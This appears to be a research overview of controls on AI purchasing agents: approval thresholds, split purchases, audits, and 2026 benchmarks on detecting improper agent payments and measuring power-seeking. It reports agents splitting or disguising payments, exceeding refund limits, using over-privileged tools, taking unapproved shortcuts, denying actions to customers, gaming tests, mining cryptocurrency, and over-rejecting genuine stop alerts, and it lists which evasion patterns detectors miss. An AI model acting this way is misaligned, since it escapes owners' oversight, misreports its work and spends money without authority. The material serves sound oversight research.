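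Software can apply a rule based on totals without considering motive. It adds each request to the planner's related purchases over, say, the past 30 days and compares the sum with the threshold. Two orders of $450 then count as $900, and the gate holds the second one. The American regulation similarly counts options, which are rights to buy more later. An official may include them under the simpler procedure only if the purchase and all its options together stay within the threshold. For the lamp shop, a three-month lease with three optional renewals should likewise count as a year's lease. The regulation also encourages officials to put related items, such as spare parts for vehicles, into a single request.

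The hard part is deciding which purchases are related. If the software groups them by supplier, it will miss a purchase split between two suppliers. If it groups everything the shop buys, the total will soon pass the threshold, and even routine purchases like packing tape will be held for approval. Grouping by purpose is closer to what the owner cares about, but if the planner states the purpose, it can keep the total under the threshold by relabelling one order.

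A cap on all spending avoids this question, though it limits the loss without alerting the owner to any particular purchase. Zhu and Wang also avoid the question by proving that splitting gains nothing, but their proof covers only acquisitions that pass through their broker.

### Audits and independent classification

Audits can find split purchases that passed every gate. Carril notes that suspected split purchases fairly often lead to an audit and cites examples from the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Federal Acquisition Regulation tells agencies to make simplified purchases with a government payment card wherever practicable. Card records help auditors because they list every payment in one place, including those a buyer treated as separate.

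Auditors could also use clustering to decide where to look first, as Palguta recommends for agencies with few inspectors. This requires a lot of data, so a company that runs thousands of purchasing agents could look for a cluster below its approval threshold, but a lamp shop with 40 payments could not. The shop's owner could instead check a few small payments at random each month, so that payments below $500 might still be checked.

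An audit comes after the purchase, so it works better for lamps, which the shop may be able to return, than for a lease that already binds the shop. A pattern of small purchases is easier to correct, since the owner can lower the planner's limits before the next purchase.

The most direct remedy for relabelling is to have someone other than the buyer choose the label. The Czech agencies estimated the value of their own contracts, and so effectively decided which rules applied to them. American officials also have an incentive to choose a favourable label, because they can use the simpler procedure for commercial products worth up to $9 million, compared with $350,000 for most other purchases. Carril's data don't show which contracts used this exception, and so can't show how often officials applied it wrongly. In general, contract values are much better evidence of splitting and understatement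 than of false categories.

The American regulation separates the two roles through what it calls bulk funding. A finance officer reserves a lump sum for a stated purpose and period, and the purchasing official can then place many orders against it without asking each time. The lamp shop's owner could similarly reserve $900 for stock from two named suppliers. The planner could split that money into any number of orders, but it couldn't pay rent by labelling it a stock purchase, because the landlord would not be one of the two suppliers.

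### Agentic Commerce Bench

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested how well software can detect these patterns when the buyer is an AI agent. The September 2026 test covered twenty classes of improper payment. Six are plain rule violations, such as exceeding a limit. Four are evasive patterns, including splitting and disguised services, in which each payment looks acceptable by itself. Six involve a genuine seller who takes too much or delivers too little, and four concern the agent's own reasoning or configuration.

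The benchmark measures detection and provides no evidence of how often agents split or disguise purchases, because Srivastava and Paul generated all the traffic artificially and decided how many sessions of each class to include. They based prices on 1,647 real online services and payment behaviour on 1,068 real transactions, but only six agents made those transactions, and one made 81.6% of them.

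The researchers tried not to make detection too easy. Each artificial agent has a limit between 2.5 and 12 times its typical payment, so no fixed amount separates good payments from bad ones. Honest prices vary, and about a fifth of payments fail, which sometimes leads an honest agent to pay twice. The researchers set the detectors' sensitivity using only clean sessions, aiming to flag no more than 10% of them. The detectors flagged 6.5% of new clean sessions.

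| Pattern | Sessions tested | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Payment over the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Gradually increasing payments | 26 | 89% |
| Splitting | 30 | 53% |
| Disguised services | 35 | 6% |
| Purchase outside the agent's permitted area | 32 | 3% |
| Rotating between payees | 27 | 0% |
| Clean traffic | 1,821 | 6.5% |

Each class has only about 30 sessions, so the margin of error is up to 19 percentage points, and the true rate for splitting could be anywhere from about 34% to 72%. The result for disguised services is clearer, because the detectors flagged only two of the 35 sessions. That is about the rate for clean traffic, so a flag gave no indication that a service was disguised. Eight of the twenty classes were no easier to detect than this.

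Splitting is easier to detect than relabelling because it leaves a pattern in the agent's payment history, which a disguised service may not do. The software can't detect that pattern, though, if it checks each payment separately or if the agent is new. Price did little to reveal disguised services in this benchmark, because the median price in each of the eight service categories was between half a cent and two cents. In the lamp shop, some disguises would be easier to spot, because a year's storage costs far more than a delivery.

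Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI and designed both the improper payments and the detectors. This might have made the detectors look better than they would in practice, which makes the poor results more believable. The evasive patterns stayed fixed during the test, and the researchers note that an adversary who adapted to the detectors would be harder to catch.

If splitting is rare, most flags would be false alarms, even though the detectors catch 53% of cases. Suppose splitting occurs in 1% of sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, the detectors would flag 53 of the 100 with splitting and about 644 of the 9,900 without it, so only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

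Reading an agent's reasoning can help detect split purchases. The researchers tried two tools on a sentence in which an agent announced a plan to split a payment. A widely used security scanner scored the sentence 0 because the scanner is designed to detect attempts to make a model ignore its rules, while a language model acting as a judge scored it 0.95. The full set of detectors flagged 72% of the 29 benchmark sessions that involved planning to evade a rule, but the reasoning texts were repetitive, with only 51 different ones among 758. This method also works only if the agent writes down its intentions.

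### The cost of checking small payments

Having a person review each flagged payment would be far too expensive in this setting. The median payment in the real transactions was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a review costs $1, or 143 times as much. At that price, running the detectors and reviewing their flags would cost 7.2 times the total value of the payments, and even at ten cents a review it would cost 1.3 times their value. They conclude that a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review each suspicious payment.

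This problem mostly disappears with larger payments. If the detectors performed equally well, the costs would equal the value of the payments when the median payment was about five cents, and would fall to 22% of that value when the median was $5. Most of that 22% would be losses the detectors missed. The lamp shop's payments are large enough for its owner to review the flagged ones. Free acquisitions, such as a payments account, still need a separate rule.

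## How AI agents behave when limits and approvals apply

Detectors caught only about half of the split purchases in Srivastava and Paul's test, but this matters less if AI agents rarely try to get round their limits. Several experiments from 2026 measure how often agents break a spending rule or take more authority than a task needs. The rates range from zero to more than 60%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

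### Looking for acts of power-seeking

*SysAdmin*, from July 2026, put seven models in charge of a Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks, such as configuring a service or creating a user account, in one conversation. The researchers ran this sequence ten times per model under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. The instructions differed in whether they included a threat to terminate the model for passing fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they included a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts.

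The researchers define power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. In one example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor also gives itself unrestricted administrator access.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the seven models tested, judged the transcripts and flagged 51 tasks. Two human annotators reviewed all 51 and found 11 of them harmless. They also reviewed 51 randomly chosen unflagged tasks, and then some more, without finding any power-seeking. The researchers used these reviews to correct the judge's scores:

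corrected rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of tasks the judge flagged, *q*₀ is the share of harmless tasks it correctly left alone (2,749 of 2,760, or 0.996), and *q*₁ is the share of real power-seeking it caught, which the researchers put at 1. The corrected rate across all tasks is 1.43%, or 40 confirmed cases in 2,800. By model, it ranges from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none of the other five exceeds 1.54%.

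The evidence for *q*₁ is weak. A sample of 51 unflagged tasks contained no missed power-seeking, but that result is statistically compatible with the judge having missed it in nearly 6% of all unflagged tasks, or more than 150 cases. The further reviews make such a large error less likely, but the researchers don't report how many they did.

To check that the judge could detect the behaviour, they also ran a positive control in which they instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and carry on after signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, and human reviewers agreed. The low rates in the main experiment therefore don't come from a judge that never flags anything. But a model that is openly following orders to seek power is easy to catch, and the control doesn't show that the judge would notice one unneeded account opened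 during a legitimate job.

### Choosing broader tools than the task needs

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for over-privilege, which means using a tool or permission with more authority than the task needs. The models received requests about email, online shopping and files, and chose among "skills" (packages of written instructions for one kind of task) and the tools for carrying them out.

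In one test, models picked one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests, using short descriptions. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, depending on the model, nearly always because the skill they picked was more powerful than necessary. In the other test, with 1,543 requests, models received a suitable skill and the full document describing its limits, then chose tools from a list of about 60. They chose over-privileged tools in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases.

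When the wording of the request made the necessary authority clear, failures in the skill test fell to between 3.3% and 16.7%. When a broader tool required fewer details from the agent, failures in the tool test rose to between 75.0% and 97.8%. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) attributes this to convenience. A narrow tool makes the agent specify a folder or an account, and a broad one often doesn't, so the easiest option carries the most authority. An agent can choose it without any bad intention. However, *FORTIS* deliberately made the broader tools more convenient, so the test shows that agents respond to convenience but not how often broader tools are more convenient in practice.

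The scoring in the tool test is also strict, since a choice counts as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference answer, even a fairly harmless one. Choosing too few tools doesn't count as a failure. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in about 26% of cases, so the paper's claim that models always err towards more authority is too strong.

Yang and colleagues used a cleaner design, with 544 simulated scenarios that each offered six tools. Three tools had limited authority and three had more, but each could do the whole job alone. The limited tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. An agent counted as over-privileged if, within five turns, it used a more powerful tool while it still had a limited one left to try.

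Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, about 2.6%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but it also chose one in 13 others after one limited tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed.

Some of these choices are defensible, because the agents had permission to use all six tools and it is reasonable to try something different after two failures. But if the lamp-shop planner's restricted login times out twice, the owner would not want the planner to switch to an administrator's login.

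Instructions to prefer limited tools reduced over-privilege, though less once those tools had started failing. After general safety training, one model refused far more harmful requests, but its over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at over-privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes training another small model by penalising any authority beyond a preset allowance for each task. The paper's measure counts attempts to exceed the allowance even if software blocks them, so it captures the agent's restraint separately from the software's protection. The share of the 2,896 test episodes with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed more tasks. Tu and Tu used part of the same test set to pick the best of three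 training runs, which probably overstates the improvement. They present the training as an addition to permission gates, not a replacement.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SysAdmin* | An act that goes beyond the task and that a judge considers power-seeking | 0% to 5.56%, by model |
| Tu and Tu, before training | Authority beyond a preset allowance | 4.56% |
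| Yang and colleagues | A more powerful tool, with a limited one still untried | 2.6% to 64.9%, by model |
| *FORTIS*, tool test | Any tool outside the reference answer | 43.8% to 61.2%, by model |

*SysAdmin* looks for acts of power-seeking, whereas *FORTIS* and Yang's group look for any use of a tool broader than necessary. The SysAdmin researchers tuned their judge to ignore unneeded administrator commands where these are standard practice, although such commands are close to what the other two studies count. The SysAdmin agents also had administrator access from the start, so they had less additional authority to seek.

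Opportunity also affects how agents behave. Every scenario in Yang's study offered a more powerful tool and made the limited ones fail, which most system administration tasks don't do. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, and its rate was 1.54% in one and 9.7% in the other.

None of these figures measures how often planners acquire resources, since a planner that uses a powerful tool once may have no new abilities afterwards. The low rates suggest that the lamp shop's planner is unlikely to set out to gather power, but the high rates suggest that it won't reliably pick the narrowest tool. The owner should therefore remove tools the planner doesn't need instead of relying on it not to use them.

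### A refund above the limit

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested a hard limit on payments. In the test, an operator asks a customer-support agent for an immediate refund of $1,200, but support staff may refund no more than $500. The correct response is to refund nothing and pass the request to someone with more authority. Six models each attempted the task ten times under four arrangements.

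| Arrangement | Where the agent finds the policy | $500 limit in software? | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | Hints in the tool descriptions | No | 3 of 60 |
| A coordinator with four specialist agents | The specialist's instructions | No | 57 of 60 |
| A coordinator with the support specialist only | The specialist's instructions | No | 54 of 60 |
| Skilder, the researchers' own product | Instructions loaded with the support role | Yes | 48 of 60 |

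When the agents had every tool available and no platform limit, they issued a refund in 54 of the 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through. But in nine trials the agent issued a $500 partial refund that nobody had requested, and in three it neither issued a refund nor properly passed the request on.

Written instructions seem to have prevented most of the refunds above the $500 limit, which fell from 54 to none. Only one call above $500 reached the software limit, which blocked it. In the other trials the agents didn't attempt one, probably because they had read the policy. The specialist agents, which had the policy but no software limit, also responded correctly in most trials.

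The nine partial refunds show a side effect of limits. Some agents treated the $500 maximum as an amount they were free to pay. A limit on each call would also have let an agent refund the full $1,200 in three parts, although the researchers report no such case. They suggest requiring the customer's recorded acceptance or a manager's authorization before a partial refund. The researchers all work for the company that sells Skilder, and the test used a simulated version of its authorization software.

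### Paying dishonest sellers

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) let 12 models spend real money, a few cents at a time. Each of the 80 payment tasks required an agent to buy data from simulated sellers within a stated budget, use the data to answer a financial question and submit an expense report. Some sellers asked for a second payment, charged more than their listed price or delivered the wrong item. The agents paid in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the researchers compared each recorded payment with the seller's quote.

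Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget errors, while GPT-6 Luna passed only 36. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one seller's trick. Agents paid again for data they had already bought in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller requested it. They accepted prices above the list price in 60 of 343 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine.

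A budget gives little protection against repeat charges. In one task, Opus and Sonnet had each spent $0.012 of a $0.024 budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001, which the researchers scored as a failure. Sonnet spent less overall, but an agent that pays whenever a seller asks again would attract dishonest sellers, and larger repeat charges could be expensive.

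Duplicate payments and charges above the listed price accounted for 110 of the 175 failed runs, and overspending was not the main cause of any. Ordinary software could catch most of these 110 failures by comparing each charge with earlier receipts and the listed price. Chen and colleagues recommend making both checks before payment.

Each model attempted each task only once, so a score of 79 out of 80 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 93% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 79 out of 80, an agent given 40 such tasks would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one, though the failure might not lose money. The tiny sums may also have affected the agents' choices. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the service they used to run the models.

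### What agents do after a refusal

Another part of Stettler's study shows how agents react when a gate stops them but a permitted route remains. In the scenario, a customer wants a refund after a service outage. Under the company's policy, the agent must open a ticket, offer a free extension and then offer a service credit. It may refund up to $500 only if the customer declines both offers. Without software to enforce this order, agents issued the refund too early in 5 to 18 of 30 trials, depending on the arrangement.

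The researchers then added a check on the order of steps to two of the arrangements, and no early refund went through. The check blocked an attempt in 20 of the 60 trials. The agent went on to complete a valid refund in 14 of those 20 trials and never completed one in the other six. At least in this small test, a refusal therefore often led the agent to follow the permitted order.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied what happens when the permitted route is also closed. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget. The agent can reduce the service's resource use and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval from the finance department. In another, the agent needs more computing power before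 a deadline and can either request it or use a higher-quota account that it was not assigned.

Each task had eight versions, which varied in features such as the clarity of the rule, the stakes and whether the official procedure worked. Each model attempted every version three times. The researchers scored the final state of the files and accounts and did not try to infer motives from the agent's written reasoning.

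Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the basic version, or 33 more cases in 210 attempts. Describing success as critical had no comparable effect.

About two thirds of the 86 cases came from two Gemini models, and 85% came from three of the seven tasks, so the average describes few models or tasks well. The 1,680 attempts also include two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, and some of the shortcuts did not involve acquiring resources.

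The result is still a warning about slow approvals, because a planner waiting for an absent owner has no permitted way to finish. The lamp shop's owner can tell the planner in advance what to do while it waits, such as record the stock order as pending and move on to the advertising. It is then acceptable for the planner to finish without the lamps.

### Relabelling remains untested

No published study appears to test directly whether agents relabel acquisitions to avoid approval. The nearest work, *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026), concerns harmful requests worded as ordinary business operations, and concludes that stricter instructions to the agents are not enough to stop such requests. The misleading descriptions in that study are part of the test, and the agents did not invent them to avoid approval.

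Agents sometimes give false accounts of what they have done. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) examined 3,120 test episodes in which AI agents served bank customers. In 287 of them, the agent broke a rule of conduct. Two AI judges agreed that in 26.1% of these, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action it had just taken. The judge that found more of these denials put the figure at 41.3%. Agents very rarely claimed to have completed something that never happened.

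This exploratory analysis doesn't establish that the agents meant to deceive anyone. An agent might change an account and then write the standard refusal the policy called for, without noticing the contradiction. Whatever the motive, a gate that relied on the agent's own description would have received false information in at least a quarter of the cases that mattered.

### Misunderstanding, eagerness or deliberate avoidance

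An agent that bypasses a gate may have misunderstood the rule, been too eager to finish the task, or deliberately avoided the check. A single transcript often fits more than one of these explanations, but each implies different behavior when the circumstances change.

| Change or observation | Misunderstanding | Eagerness to finish | Deliberate avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule becomes clearer | Far fewer violations | Somewhat fewer | Little change |
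| The permitted route closes | Little change | More violations | More violations |
| The shortcut stops being useful | Little change | Fewer violations | Fewer violations |
| The agent learns that someone is watching | Little change | Little change | Fewer violations, or better hidden ones |
| The agent reports on its work | Openly | Usually openly | With omissions or false descriptions |

Misunderstanding clearly explains some cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high in *SysAdmin* partly because it treated a visible list of upcoming tasks as permission to start them, and sometimes because it invented tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It rejected 60% to 70% of genuine security alerts with instructions to abandon a task, believing that someone was impersonating the operator. An agent that makes this mistake could also ignore an owner who withdraws an approval.

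Agents can also miss a budget because they get the arithmetic wrong. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, with and without extended reasoning, on assembling baskets of goods within a budget that no software enforced, taking account of coupons and delivery fees. The proposed baskets met the budget in 53.6% to 87.3% of cases. Extended reasoning improved the result for eight models, including GPT-5.5, which went from 61.9% to 86.3%. It would probably not have helped so much if the models had been overspending on purpose. Some budgets set a range, so some of the failures were baskets that cost too little.

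The evidence for eagerness is broader. Agents in Yang's study turned to powerful tools mostly after other tools had failed, and agents in *Instrumental Choices* took shortcuts more often when there was no other way to finish. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 8.7% of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, although Gemini's confusion may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below the 70% threshold, and it stated this aim openly in its reasoning.

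However, describing success as critical had no comparable effect, though it should have led to more shortcuts if eagerness simply meant wanting to succeed. The agents seem to respond more to being stuck than to being told that the task is important.

Deliberate avoidance has the least support, but it is the hardest to measure. Concealment had the lowest average score of the five kinds of power-seeking in *SysAdmin*, at 0.25%. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini sometimes knowingly defeated a check, writing that they would make a test pass without doing the work it was supposed to verify. Those checks measured the quality of the models' work and did not control purchases, so it is uncertain whether the models would treat an approval the same way. Eagerness doesn't explain well why the agent in *Let It Flow* diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training, because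 the mining did nothing for its task.

An agent's written reasoning can help to separate the explanations, but it may not reflect what produced the action. Changing one condition at a time is more reliable, and the matched versions in *Instrumental Choices* are a good model. A similar test for splitting would give a planner the same shopping list with and without a $500 approval threshold. If its orders became smaller only when the threshold applied, the rule would be the cause. Researchers could then distinguish splitting from buying less by checking whether the planner still bought the full quantity.
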